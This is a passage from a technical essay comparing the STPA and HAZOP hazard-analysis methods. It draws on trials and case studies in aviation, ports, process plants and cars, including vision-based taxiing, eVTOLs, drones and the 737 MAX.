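Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to find out why a process model could be flawed, rather than stop at "flawed process model". For sensors, their suggested causes include inaccurate measurement and "unanticipated conditions in the sensor environment". A shadow parallel to the centreline is one such condition, but the phrase does not help anyone think of it. Analysts of a learned component need to know which images produce large errors, and neither STPA nor HAZOP helps them find out. Researchers have since developed versions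 of STPA for learned components, including DeepSTPA and RL-STPA.

Engineers can look for those images with other methods, such as the one in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. The researchers calculated the starting positions from which a taxiing aircraft would leave the runway, and compared them with those for a controller that had perfect vision. The extra failures were concentrated near the runway's edges. The researchers then simulated a run from one of the unsafe positions and found the misleading runway marking by examining the images along the way. They also noticed that the camera's view differed between matching positions to the left and right of the centreline.

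STPA can make such a search more useful by helping engineers decide how large an error must be to matter. If they reduced the total delay in the taxi example from 5 seconds to 3, the aircraft would drift 2.6 m after reaching the alarm threshold, leaving 1.4 m before the 7 m limit. An estimate more than 1.4 m too small would use up this margin. Engineers could then search for images that cause errors that large, rather than for every image that reduces accuracy.

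### Are the four categories complete?

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but their handbook does not include the proof. A simple argument supports the claim. In any situation, a controller either gives a control action or does not. If it gives one and a hazard follows, the fault must lie in the action itself (including its amount and direction), its timing or its duration.

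This argument covers the ways in which a control action can be unsafe, but not the contexts in which it might be. Leveson's slides include formal definitions by Thomas that make the difference clear. For a hazard *h*, a control action *a* and a context *c*:

- HP(*h*, *a*, *c*) is true if giving *a* in context *c* causes *h*.
- HNP(*h*, *a*, *c*) is true if not giving *a* in context *c* causes *h*.

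Analysts test these statements for every context in a set that they must supply themselves. If the set omits a dangerous context, they can work through all four categories and still miss the danger.

The number of contexts also grows quickly. For pilot takeover, the aircraft may be left of the centreline, on it or right of it. It may be moving left, straight ahead or right, and the pilot may or may not be able to see the line. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts, or 72 questions across the four categories. Each extra yes-or-no condition, such as whether the runway is wet, doubles both numbers.

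The formal definitions provide a useful check. Thomas requires that there be no context in which giving a control action and withholding it both cause a hazard. Low sun that affects both the pilot and the network violates this requirement. The pilot cannot take over safely without seeing the centreline, but leaving the controller in charge is also unsafe because it is steering towards the shadow. The pilot needs another option, such as stopping the aircraft. Analysts can find this problem with the check only if they have listed low sun as a context.

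The completeness claim is even less reassuring about test failure B. Steering away from the centreline is unsafe in any light, so analysts can identify that unsafe control action without thinking of shadows. The shadow is relevant only in the fourth step, where analysts look for causes, and Leveson and Thomas do not claim that this step is complete.

### Interactions missing from the diagram

Analysts can also miss an interaction because the control structure does not show it. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it usually omits physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how fire spreads. TaxiNet had a problem of this kind when the aircraft's own shadow entered the camera's view. The control structure would have no arrow for the shadow, because the shadow was neither a command nor feedback.

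Shared power supplies can be just as easy to overlook. In a 2013 incident that Leveson and Thomas describe, an aircraft battery malfunctioned and produced smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke removal system, so the system's valves could not move. A diagram of commands and feedback might show the system and its valves but not that power connection. Analysts could still find the problem in the fourth step, where they should consider loss of power as a possible cause, but they would have to look beyond the diagram.

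Some mistakes in the diagram do little harm. If analysts label a control action as feedback, they will skip it in the third step but should still ask in the fourth what happens if it is late or missing. If they leave an interaction out altogether, they will miss it in both steps.

The contents of the diagram depend on who draws it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to the use of AI coding agents inside a company. They acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, which allow others to check analysts' judgements but do not remove those judgements. HAZOP results also depend on the team's choices.

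### Weaker guidance for loss scenarios

The fourth step has looser rules than the third. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes a practitioner's complaint that the process for unsafe control actions works well but the one for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". Leveson and Thomas provide a detailed model of possible causes in an appendix to the handbook, but they call it "almost surely incomplete" and warn against using it as a checklist. They recommend involving experts who know how the system works.

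Thomas proposes a more formal procedure with four classes of scenario:

1. The controller receives correct feedback but still gives an unsafe control action.
2. The controller receives wrong or missing feedback.
3. The controller gives a safe control action, but it does not reach the process correctly.
4. The process receives a safe control action but responds unsafely.

Analysts write a broad scenario for each class, look for solutions and only then add detail. Thomas demonstrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which made the landing sensors briefly signal that it had touched down. The computer then shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. For the first class, analysts would ask what happens if the feedback correctly shows that the lander is in the air but the computer still shuts off the engines.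 This leads to a simple requirement, missing from the real software, that the computer must not shut off the engines without a current landing signal.

The example is persuasive about the requirement, but Thomas chose it knowing what had gone wrong. He reports that the procedure was more rigorous and repeatable in tests and often reveals unknown flaws, but that its extra steps and rules take longer to teach. In test failure B, the procedure would direct analysts to the second class, wrong feedback, but they would still have to work out that a shadow could cause it.

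### No probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that probabilities suit random failures, whereas software and people do not fail at random. They point out that the manufacturer of the batteries in the 2013 incident expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Their argument fits test failure A well because the overshoot has no failure rate.

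Aircraft manufacturers still have to meet the FAA's probability limits, so they need fault trees or similar methods alongside STPA. ICAO notes that some users see STPA's lack of numbers as a hindrance, and accepts that numbers can be valuable for the purely technical parts of a system. The lack of probabilities also makes it harder to decide which problems to fix first. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses each could cause, but this does not separate a frequent cause of a serious accident from a very rare one. In the taxi example, all eight unsafe control actions lead to the same hazard and the same losses, so they would rank equally.

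## Trials of both methods on the same system

Judging by the procedures alone, analysts should reach test failure A more directly with STPA than with HAZOP, and neither method should help them much in finding the shadow in test failure B. Few researchers have checked such expectations by applying both methods to the same system and comparing what each finds, and the published trials mostly concern ports, cars and chemical plants rather than aircraft.

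### A container terminal

The trial most similar to automated taxiing comes from VTT, a Finnish research centre. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) studied a concept for driverless machines that carry containers around a port. Ports usually keep such machines in a separate area, but in this concept they would share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians. One computer system manages the terminal's operations, a second sends each driverless machine the next part of its route, and a third controls access to the area.

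Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP. All five had several years' experience of traditional methods, but only one member of the STPA team had used STPA before, and that person led the STPA analysis. The two teams first agreed on a detailed definition of the system so that they would analyse the same thing at a similar level of detail, and they exchanged some ideas while doing so. The two analyses took about the same time.

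The teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the autonomy problems involved commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for these. Extra guide words might have helped HAZOP with autonomy, but the VTT researchers did not come up with any.

This is slight evidence in HAZOP's favor, since test failure A is also a timing problem. But the trial doesn't show whether either team found a case where several permitted delays add up.

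Heikkilä and colleagues credit STPA with always including a context in its scenarios, such as the conditions around the machine, and with prompting analysts to ask whether feedback confirms that a machine carried out a command. They also repeat the objection that HAZOP assumes the intended behaviour is safe, but their trial doesn't really test that objection. They describe no particular hazard that the STPA team found and the HAZOP team missed, and they give no counts.

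Their practical observations are more informative because they come from using the methods. Drawing the STPA control structure helped to expose gaps in the design, but it was very difficult without a detailed description of the system, and it was hard to tell whether the diagram was complete. STPA's fixed sentence patterns made the results easy for outsiders to follow, but they also produced a lot of text, which sometimes got in the way of group work and gave no quick overview of the main problems. HAZOP required less of its participants, who needed only to understand the idea of a deviation and could rely on a skilled facilitator for the rest.

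Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that both methods suit autonomous machinery. They think STPA complements HAZOP and could possibly replace it, but say this needs more research.

### Emergency braking and process plants

In automatic emergency braking for cars, as in the taxi example, sensors interpret the scene ahead, a computer decides what to do and a person may not react in time. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) considers four methods for such a system: HAZOP, STPA, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in several functions can combine to cause trouble.

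Sun and Li evaluated the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a framework for explaining why people adopt new information systems. Studies that use it typically ask people how useful they expect a tool to be, how much effort it will take and whether their organisation supports it. The answers matter to a manufacturer because engineers will not find hazards with a method they refuse to use. But engineers can find a method convenient and still miss hazards with it, so a good acceptance score is little evidence that a method would find test failure A or B. Sun and Li also discuss combining the methods, which makes sense if their advantages differ.

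Ship-to-ship transfer of liquefied natural gas poses the problem of emergent behaviour more directly. Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019), in *Hazard analysis*, point out that a modern process system has several controllers, whose interaction can cause an accident even when each manages its own part correctly. They compared STPA with HAZOP on a gas transfer to find out whether STPA could replace the older method. They concluded that STPA complements HAZOP, although they had started from the view that HAZOP cannot deal properly with complex systems. They caution that one case is not enough to establish this for the rest of the industry.

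Heikkilä and colleagues list two other process-industry studies among the earlier comparisons: Yousefi and Rodriguez (2019), in *Using a system theory based method (STAMP) for hazard analysis*, and Rodríguez and Díaz, in *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*. Both start from dissatisfaction with the established methods. Rodríguez and Díaz argue that "HAZOP is not enough" because costly accidents still happen despite better safety systems. These accidents show that something is missing, but they don't show whether STPA would have supplied it. After reviewing the earlier comparisons, Heikkilä and colleagues could not say that either method was clearly better.

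### Does STPA always find more?

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim in the *STPA Handbook*. They write that in all of the many evaluations of STPA against older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found. They say it also found many more, often involving software or no failure, and took much less time and money. The *STPA Primer* likewise describes the causes found with STPA as a "superset" of those found with other techniques, and refers to data from real projects and experiments.

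Heikkilä and colleagues object that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. Leveson and Thomas say in their preface that they left out references because they were writing a practical guide, and a footnote directs readers to the website of MIT's STPA workshops for presentations on some of the evaluations. Readers therefore cannot easily check which evaluations Leveson and Thomas counted, or whether they left out any with contrary results. VTT's two analyses took a similar amount of time, which does not fit the claim about cost either.

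Published work supports part of the claim. Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) compared STPA with the fault trees that engineers had used to certify the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo spacecraft. They reported that STPA found all the causes in the fault trees and others, including problems in software and system design. However, Leveson and Thomas were among the co-authors. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, note that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had created STPA or helped to develop it. Such people are likely to apply STPA well, so their results deserve attention, but they are also likely to want it to perform better than the other methods.

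Sulaman and colleagues also ran a trial, with FMEA in place of HAZOP, on a car system that used radar and a camera to detect obstacles ahead. The system warned the driver of a likely collision and, if the driver did not respond, applied the brakes and reduced the engine's torque. One researcher had analysed it with STPA in an earlier study. A second, with long experience of safety-critical systems in industry, then applied FMEA using the same documents but without looking at the STPA results. The researchers did not time the work precisely, but estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

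The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both lists, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. Their list of matches gives a slightly different picture. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA. That leaves 11 hazards, not 9, that only the STPA analyst found. The percentages they publish for each type of hazard fit this second count:

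| Type of hazard | Found with both | Only with STPA | Only with FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different hazards in total | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because some hazards belong to several types.

STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA, an older method, found. In one of them, a software defect might stop the brakes from switching from automatic to manual control, which the FMEA analyst rated as one of the most serious risks in the system. The equivalent in an aircraft is a failed pilot takeover. STPA's fourth step covers this kind of failure, since the analyst looks for reasons a safe control action might not be carried out. The FMEA analyst missed three hazards in which the car brakes unnecessarily. Analysts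 using STPA are led directly to such hazards when they consider when giving a command is unsafe.

The trial is not an exact test of the handbook's method. The analyst used an earlier two-step version of STPA, and many of the "hazards" in this study, such as a missing signal, are what the handbook would now call causes or unsafe control actions. A more experienced analyst might also have found the missing eight, but the same could be said in defence of FMEA. The trial does show that someone can follow an established version of STPA and overlook problems that FMEA finds, so it would be unwise to drop the older methods because of the handbook's claim.

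For the hazards that both analysts found, STPA explained the causes in more detail than FMEA and more often covered communication errors, such as a signal that arrives late. STPA also found all five interaction hazards in the table, while FMEA found three. STPA would be expected to do better here, but the difference is only two hazards, and the researcher who applied STPA also did the initial sorting of hazards into types. The result does not simply carry over to HAZOP, because its guide words can lead analysts to consider late or misdirected information even when no part has failed.

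### A fertilizer plant with a known flaw

The trials so far share a weakness in that nobody knows which hazards the analysts should have found. One way around this is to choose a system with a flaw that has already caused an incident, without telling the analysts about either.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes one such trial, which Jamal and colleagues reported in 2022, on the part of a fertilizer plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed the design and recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down.

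A team of STPA experts then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. Leveson reports that they anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that followed it. Their team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If "time" means hours spent in meetings, they used less than a quarter of the person-hours.

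Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing feedback, unsafe logic in the automation, operators' mistaken beliefs about what the automation would do, or conflicts between controllers. In one such conflict, the same condition triggers an automatic shutdown and prompts a person to open a valve. This is an example of an emergent failure, since the automation and the person may each be following their instructions.

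This is the best direct evidence that STPA can find emergent failures that a competent HAZOP team misses. It is weaker than it looks, because the HAZOP team had already missed the flaw before anyone applied STPA. Even if the methods were equally good and each had an even chance of finding the flaw, STPA would do better than HAZOP half the time and tie with it the other half. A fair trial would also include flaws that HAZOP had found. Those are harder to identify, because engineers can correct them before the plant opens, and then no incident follows to show that the HAZOP team was right.

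Leveson also does not give the number of STPA recommendations or say how many of the 436 HAZOP actions the STPA team would have missed. The STPA team could ask questions about the design, but she does not say whether the people who answered knew about the fire. She is not a neutral judge of STPA, and her co-author Thomas appears to be an author of the study she cites. An independent team should repeat the trial before anyone treats the result as typical, although none of this shows that the result is wrong.

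Leveson and Thomas mention other cases in which only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, but they give no details. The nuclear industry would be a natural place to look for such cases, because the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has studied hazard analysis for digital controls in nuclear plants. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting record describes an EPRI presentation that compared the strengths of six approaches. Researchers at VTT have also reviewed HAZOP, STPA and two other methods for nuclear controls. Reviews like these can help engineers choose a method, but they do not test whether analysts find a flaw they don't know about.

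EPRI concluded from its research that no single method was adequate for digital hazards. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining parts of STPA with fault trees.

### What a trial of this size can show

Each trial that compared what analysts found had one team, or one person, for each method, so a difference in results may come from the method or from the people. Leveson complains that in trials where STPA did badly, the HAZOP teams are usually experts while the STPA teams are often beginners, and that researchers often choose very simple systems. VTT's trial fits the first part of her description, with one experienced STPA user out of three. A good result for STPA may likewise owe something to unusually able analysts.

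Contact between the teams makes the methods look more alike than they are. At VTT, the researchers discussed the system together before splitting into teams, so one team may have given the other an idea that its own method would not have prompted. In the car trial, the two analysts worked separately but then decided together which of their hazards matched. The second analyst added one match the first had overlooked, which shows how easily the totals can change.

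Even careful counts are hard to compare because the two methods produce different kinds of result. In the taxi example, the HAZOP worksheet has six deviations and the STPA table has eight unsafe control actions, but this does not mean that STPA found two more problems. All of them lead to the same hazard. Test failure B explains two of the HAZOP rows, LESS and OTHER THAN. In STPA, it could explain both a command to steer away from the centreline and a pilot handing back control too soon. A researcher could reasonably count it as one shared finding or as two, and the choice would affect which method seemed to do better.

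Nor do the lists show how many hazards both methods missed. The car trial allows a rough estimate. Counting matched hazards once, the FMEA analyst found 19 different hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of those, or 58%. If he also found 58% of all the hazards in the system, his 22 would imply a total of

22 ÷ (11/19) = 38

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, so both would have missed about eight. This assumes that the hazards one analyst finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the real number missed could well be higher.

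Sulaman and colleagues suggest improving such trials by using teams of three or four people for each method and having experienced analysts compile a thorough list of hazards as a benchmark. Several teams per method would be better still, particularly if researchers assigned people to them at random, because the differences between teams using the same method would show how much the results depend on the people. Researchers would also need to agree in advance on what counts as finding a hazard, and have someone who doesn't know which method produced a result decide whether it qualifies.

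Neither the container terminal trial nor the fertilizer plant trial shows whether analysts would realise that a camera system could mistake a shadow for a runway centreline. The problems that Heikkilä and colleagues describe at the terminal involve commands and their timing, and the plant's flaw lay in its control logic. To test how well each method finds failures in learned components, researchers would have to score the specific conditions that each team predicted, and give no credit for a general answer such as "the network gives a wrong estimate".

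Literature searches found no trial of both HAZOP and STPA on the same aircraft system with a learned component, though manufacturers may have run such trials without publishing them. The FAA has sponsored a project in which experts from several aviation authorities and NASA tried STPA on real systems, but they compared it with current approaches in general rather than with HAZOP specifically.

TaxiNet would make a good subject for the missing trial. Fremont and colleagues have already identified three conditions in which its original network did badly. Researchers could give the design and a description of the training images to several teams unfamiliar with those results, then count how many of the three conditions each team predicted.

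## Aviation case studies and the 737 MAX

Most aviation evidence comes from studies that used only one of the two methods, sometimes alongside the functional hazard assessment (FHA) and fault trees that manufacturers already use for certification. These studies usually report how many unsafe control actions or failures the analysts listed. For emergent behaviour, it matters more whether the list includes harm that arises while every part meets its specification, as in test failure A, and whether the method led the analysts to it.

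### Comparisons with the certification process

ARP 4761, the predecessor of ARP4761A, uses an aircraft's wheel brakes as a worked example. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to the same brakes in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. They argue that automation has made harmful interactions and mistaken requirements much harder to recognise, and that the ARP 4761 process is therefore of limited use for modern, software-heavy aircraft.

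Brakes are a good example for this argument. In the Warsaw accident, the wheel brakes came on late because of the software's logic, so engineers would have had no failure rate to enter in a fault tree. But a worked example in a guidance document mainly shows engineers how to follow the process, and an assessment of an actual brake system might cover more. Leveson and Thomas are also not neutral judges of STPA. The comparison leaves out HAZOP, so it provides little evidence about guide words.

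In *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, a study from India's National Aerospace Laboratories, Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026) analysed a system that helps pilots avoid a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Sensors measure this angle, and if it gets too steep, a computer shakes the pilot's control column as a warning. If the pilot does not respond, the computer pushes the column forward to lower the nose.

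The FHA listed eight failure conditions, and the fault trees gave 12 minimal combinations of failures that could cause the two most severe ones. Using STPA, the researchers listed 31 unsafe control actions and reported that nine were critical hazards absent from the other analyses. In one of the two they describe, the column pusher acts late because a sensor's signal keeps dropping out, a plausible timing problem that a fault tree could easily miss. In the other, the angle-of-attack reading is wrong during an extreme manoeuvre and nothing alerts the crew. This is less convincing as a new discovery because the researchers' own summary of the FHA already includes "Unannunciated AoA error" and grades it catastrophic.

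The full list of 31 entries does not show which nine are new. Six entries for the pilot reappear for the co-pilot, and three more repeat an earlier command with the same types of error, which leaves 22 different entries. None of the entries states a context, although Leveson and Thomas require one, and some describe faulty sensor outputs rather than commands. The list covers the system failing to move the control surfaces, moving them at the wrong time and moving them for too long. It does not cover the system moving them when it should not move them at all, such as pushing the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall.

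Nanda and colleagues conclude that engineers should use all three methods: the FHA to grade severity, fault trees to calculate probabilities and STPA to find interactions. They also cite a flight-test study by Castilho and colleagues (2018), who applied STPA to a light aircraft taking off in a crosswind. They identified mistimed rudder reversals that could lead to loss of control, a timing hazard like the late column pusher.

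Experts from the FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, ICAO and NASA took part in a joint evaluation that also favoured STPA. It concluded that STPA goes beyond current practice in identifying interactions relevant to regulators' safety objectives, according to *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This endorsement is more independent than one from STPA's developers, but current practice in aircraft certification does not normally include HAZOP.

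### Air taxis and hundreds of unsafe control actions

Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), which companies are developing as air taxis. Their example was a flight from London Heliport to Silverstone Aerodrome with a pilot on board and no autonomous flying. They drew five control structures, covering regulatory preparation, flight preparation, take-off, cruise and landing. The controllers included the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), air traffic control, the airfields, the operator and the pilot.

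| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| Unsafe control actions given high priority | 110 |
| Causes found for those 110 | 377 |
| Requirements proposed to deal with the causes | 432 |
| Different high-priority requirements | 124 |
| Requirements not covered by existing rules, policies or procedures | 56 |

One of the 317 is a good example of an emergent failure. An air traffic controller clears an eVTOL to continue at a height or on a route that conflicts with another aircraft, because neither the controller nor the eVTOL's crew knows that the other aircraft has left its planned route. The clearance would have been safe if the other aircraft had been where the controller believed it was. The analysts traced the feedback to the controller, found that nothing would correct this belief, and proposed automatic alerts for aircraft that deviate from their expected position,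 height or speed.

Many of the other results concern administration. For instance, the CAA should regularly review the performance of the team that issues notices to pilots. Such reviews may be worthwhile, but this result does not identify a specific dangerous interaction. Of the 56 gaps, 27 also apply to existing helicopter flights, so a gap in the rules does not necessarily mean a new hazard. The analysts treated the aircraft as a black box, so the study could not reveal harmful interactions within it, such as those between its battery and its flight controls.

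A list of several hundred items is difficult to act on, and STPA has no procedure for ranking them by likelihood. In a companion paper, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, describe how the team chose the 110. (They count 318 unsafe control actions, one more than in the main paper.) The ranking combines three things:

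- The severity of the worst loss, on a scale from 20 for the most serious loss of life down to 1 for a slight effect on the mission.
- The importance of the controller, based on its position in the control structure.
- Experts' scores for factors such as how likely the action is, how easily people would detect it and how much it would disrupt operations.

The severity scale combines safety and business losses. Complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16, while damage costing up to 75% of the aircraft's value scores 13. Deaths and serious injuries score higher than both, so this may not affect the most dangerous cases, but it could rank a commercial problem above a damaged aircraft.

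Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, then ranked the proposed requirements. They gave each one a score:

score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × novelty + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost

The "type" score is highest for designs that eliminate the cause and lowest for training and procedures. The "novelty" score is higher if existing regulations do not cover the requirement. Quick, cheap changes also score higher. These scores are then combined with the priority of the unsafe control action that each requirement addresses. The results contributed to a CAA publication on the risks of eVTOL operations, which suggests that regulators found the ranked list usable.

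Both rankings include a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly varies the scores at random to see how much the order changes. For the requirements, the team varied each factor by 10% either way. The simulation shows whether small disagreements between experts would change the order, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

For emergent failures, the bigger risk is that the team ranked the unsafe control actions before looking for their causes. It then looked for causes of only the top 110, so the other 207 have no loss scenarios. In test failure A, experts might judge a late takeover unlikely because the monitor and the pilot both meet their limits. They would find that the combined delay is too long only in the fourth step, which the analysis might never reach.

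### Small drones and a flight-test aircraft

In *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (2017), Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou used STPA to produce a checklist for consumer drones. They analysed nine commands, such as "ascend" and "turn", and identified 20 unsafe control actions and 31 possible causes. They used these to derive 70 safety requirements for aviation authorities, manufacturers, users and the drones' automation.

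They then compared the requirements with the manuals of 19 popular drones from ten manufacturers. The best drone met 78% of the requirements for manufacturers and the worst met 30%. More expensive drones generally met more of them. STPA can therefore produce requirements specific enough to check against a product. The comparison does not show that drones meeting fewer requirements have more accidents, and a manual may leave out a feature that the drone has.

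The study is weaker evidence about emergence. Its table of unsafe control actions covers only whether giving or not giving a command is dangerous and has no entries for timing or duration, so an analysis in this form could overlook test failure A. The researchers also left developing loss scenarios to later work. The causes they give are the kind of list Leveson and Thomas warn against, mostly separate items such as radio interference, glare on the display or a drone that someone dropped before the flight.

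A flight-test team in the Netherlands found that STPA made interactions clearer. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner applied STPA to a remotely piloted, 1:8.5 scale Airbus A320 model with six electric propellers. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways these could be unsafe.

One of these arises when the operator on the ground takes control back from a computer. While the computer is flying the aircraft, someone may knock the throttle lever, for example when two operators swap seats. When the operator then switches to manual control, the aircraft may lose controlled flight because the throttle is no longer where the operator left it. Neither the lever nor the displays show the throttle's position. In a related case, an indicator shows that the computer is ready to take control but not whether it has done so. In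 both cases, the lever, the computer and the displays can all be working as designed. The team's remedies for the first case were to ban seat swaps during flight and have the operator note the throttle position before handing over.

A HAZOP team could find the throttle problem by making the handover a node and asking what happens if the thrust is MORE or LESS than the operator expects. Nobody tried this, so the study doesn't show that STPA was necessary, but it does show how the STPA procedure helped. McCafferty and Bumgardner report that setting probabilities aside stopped the team from dismissing an error because "the operator would never do that" and made them ask in what circumstances an operator might.

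Drawing the control structure also corrected the team's misunderstandings. One component the team had taken for a controller was a network switch. Every team member insisted that a command to roll the aircraft did not move its flaps. The documentation suggested that it did, and the engineer who programmed the controller then acknowledged that such a command was still in the code, though inactive.

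The main drawback of STPA was the time it took. McCafferty and Bumgardner estimate that they needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials to become comfortable with it, and they say the analysis took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes much less time than older methods, although a second analysis would go faster.

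They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failure modes with STPA, partly because of the scope they chose. They left out component failures, which an earlier analysis had already covered, and considered only scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command, not those in which a safe command has no effect. But some of the difficulty comes from the method itself. STPA could identify "aircraft performance is limited" as a hazard but could not show whether the team had picked the right batteries.

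The team removed unsafe control actions that depended on several failures or on another unsafe action, so that each remedy could address a particular controller or command. One of the removed actions would have required incorrect start-up and handover procedures, poor communication and an inattentive operator. Such a combination may be unlikely, but accidents often involve several small problems at once. An STPA team that adds such a rule can therefore discard emergent failures.

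### HAZOP for unmanned aircraft

There is less published work on HAZOP for aircraft. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, note that HAZOP is recommended practice in air traffic control, but that the aircraft standards ARP 4754 and ARP 4761 do not mention it. They argue that unmanned aircraft blur this division between air traffic control and aircraft, because the aircraft, the ground station, the operator and air traffic control share the work of keeping the aircraft safe.

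In one HAZOP example, an unmanned aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from other traffic. The analysts treat the command to make an avoiding manoeuvre as a parameter and apply guide words such as NO, EARLY, LATE and CONFLICTING. Under NO, the aircraft does not detect the other traffic and so does not turn. In the worksheet, they call for a collision avoidance system that works without help from air traffic control. This is sensible, but it addresses a function that fails to act.

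The emergent failure appears in an earlier paper, also called *Hazards in Advising Autonomy* (2011), in which the same researchers simulated two aircraft following the Rules of the Air. These rules require an aircraft to give way to traffic on its right, and two aircraft meeting head-on to both turn right. In one run, the aircraft started half a nautical mile apart and came within 449 feet of each other, even though both manoeuvred legally. When the researchers changed the starting bearing by nine degrees, a separate emergency manoeuvre took over and the aircraft came no closer than 1,788 feet. In other cases, the aircraft settled onto parallel tracks at nearly the same speed, which the researchers had not expected.

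Guide words did not produce these results. A HAZOP team could apply LESS to the distance between the aircraft and ask how it might fall below 500 feet, and an STPA team could ask when a legal turn would be unsafe. But either team would need a simulation to find out which starting positions are dangerous, because the danger depends on how each aircraft's movements change the other's next decision.

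Downes and Chung propose combining the two methods. Analysts would apply guide words to commands, as STPA does, and then search the control loop for flaws behind each deviation. The researchers scored six pairs of methods, and HAZOP with STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, came first with 46 points. The next best pairs scored 28. They accept that this scoring is somewhat subjective. It reflects what they expected each method to cover, not hazards that separate teams found.

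*Dynamic Risk Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)* (Chowdhury, 2023), a University of Alberta thesis, combines HAZOP with FMEA for drones that photograph farms or look for methane leaks in pipelines. It covers failures such as flat batteries, lost radio links, faulty satellite navigation, strong winds and poor planning. Industry experts reviewed the proposed controls, and the thesis includes a checklist of risks and remedies for operators.

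Most of these failures involve a single fault. This is partly because the thesis aimed to make missions more reliable, so it would be unfair to conclude that HAZOP cannot find interactions. Several entries closely resemble the causes that Plioutsias and colleagues listed with STPA, including radio interference and an operator who does not understand the terms on the display. The wording is similar enough that some entries may come from the earlier study, so the overlap is not independent evidence that the methods give the same results. But it does show that an STPA analysis without loss scenarios can look much like a conventional list of failures.

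### A swarm of drones

When many aircraft respond to one another, emergent behaviour is harder to foresee than in any of these examples. Kaloudi and Li considered a drone swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to the drones' sensors. The drones then misjudge their own state and give the wrong control commands. Because the drones depend on one another, these errors can spread and grow.

Kaloudi and Li compared four methods that cover both accidents and attacks. One was STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that includes cybersecurity. They judged that STPA-SafeSec could deal with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects others, and with feedback that amplifies a disturbance. A version of FMEA covered only individual components. STPA-SafeSec's results are descriptions rather than probabilities, so it handled uncertainty less well than Bayesian networks, which calculate how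 evidence changes the probability of an event.

The comparison did not include HAZOP among its four methods, so it does not show whether HAZOP would do better or worse than STPA. It was also a conceptual assessment. A control structure can include the feedback between drones, but analysts would still have to calculate whether a small error dies out or grows, as with the two aircraft in the simulation. Kaloudi and Li conclude that existing methods need improvement and that emergent risks may need a new method.

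### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high. MCAS used the reading from only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On both flights that reading was much higher than the true angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed.

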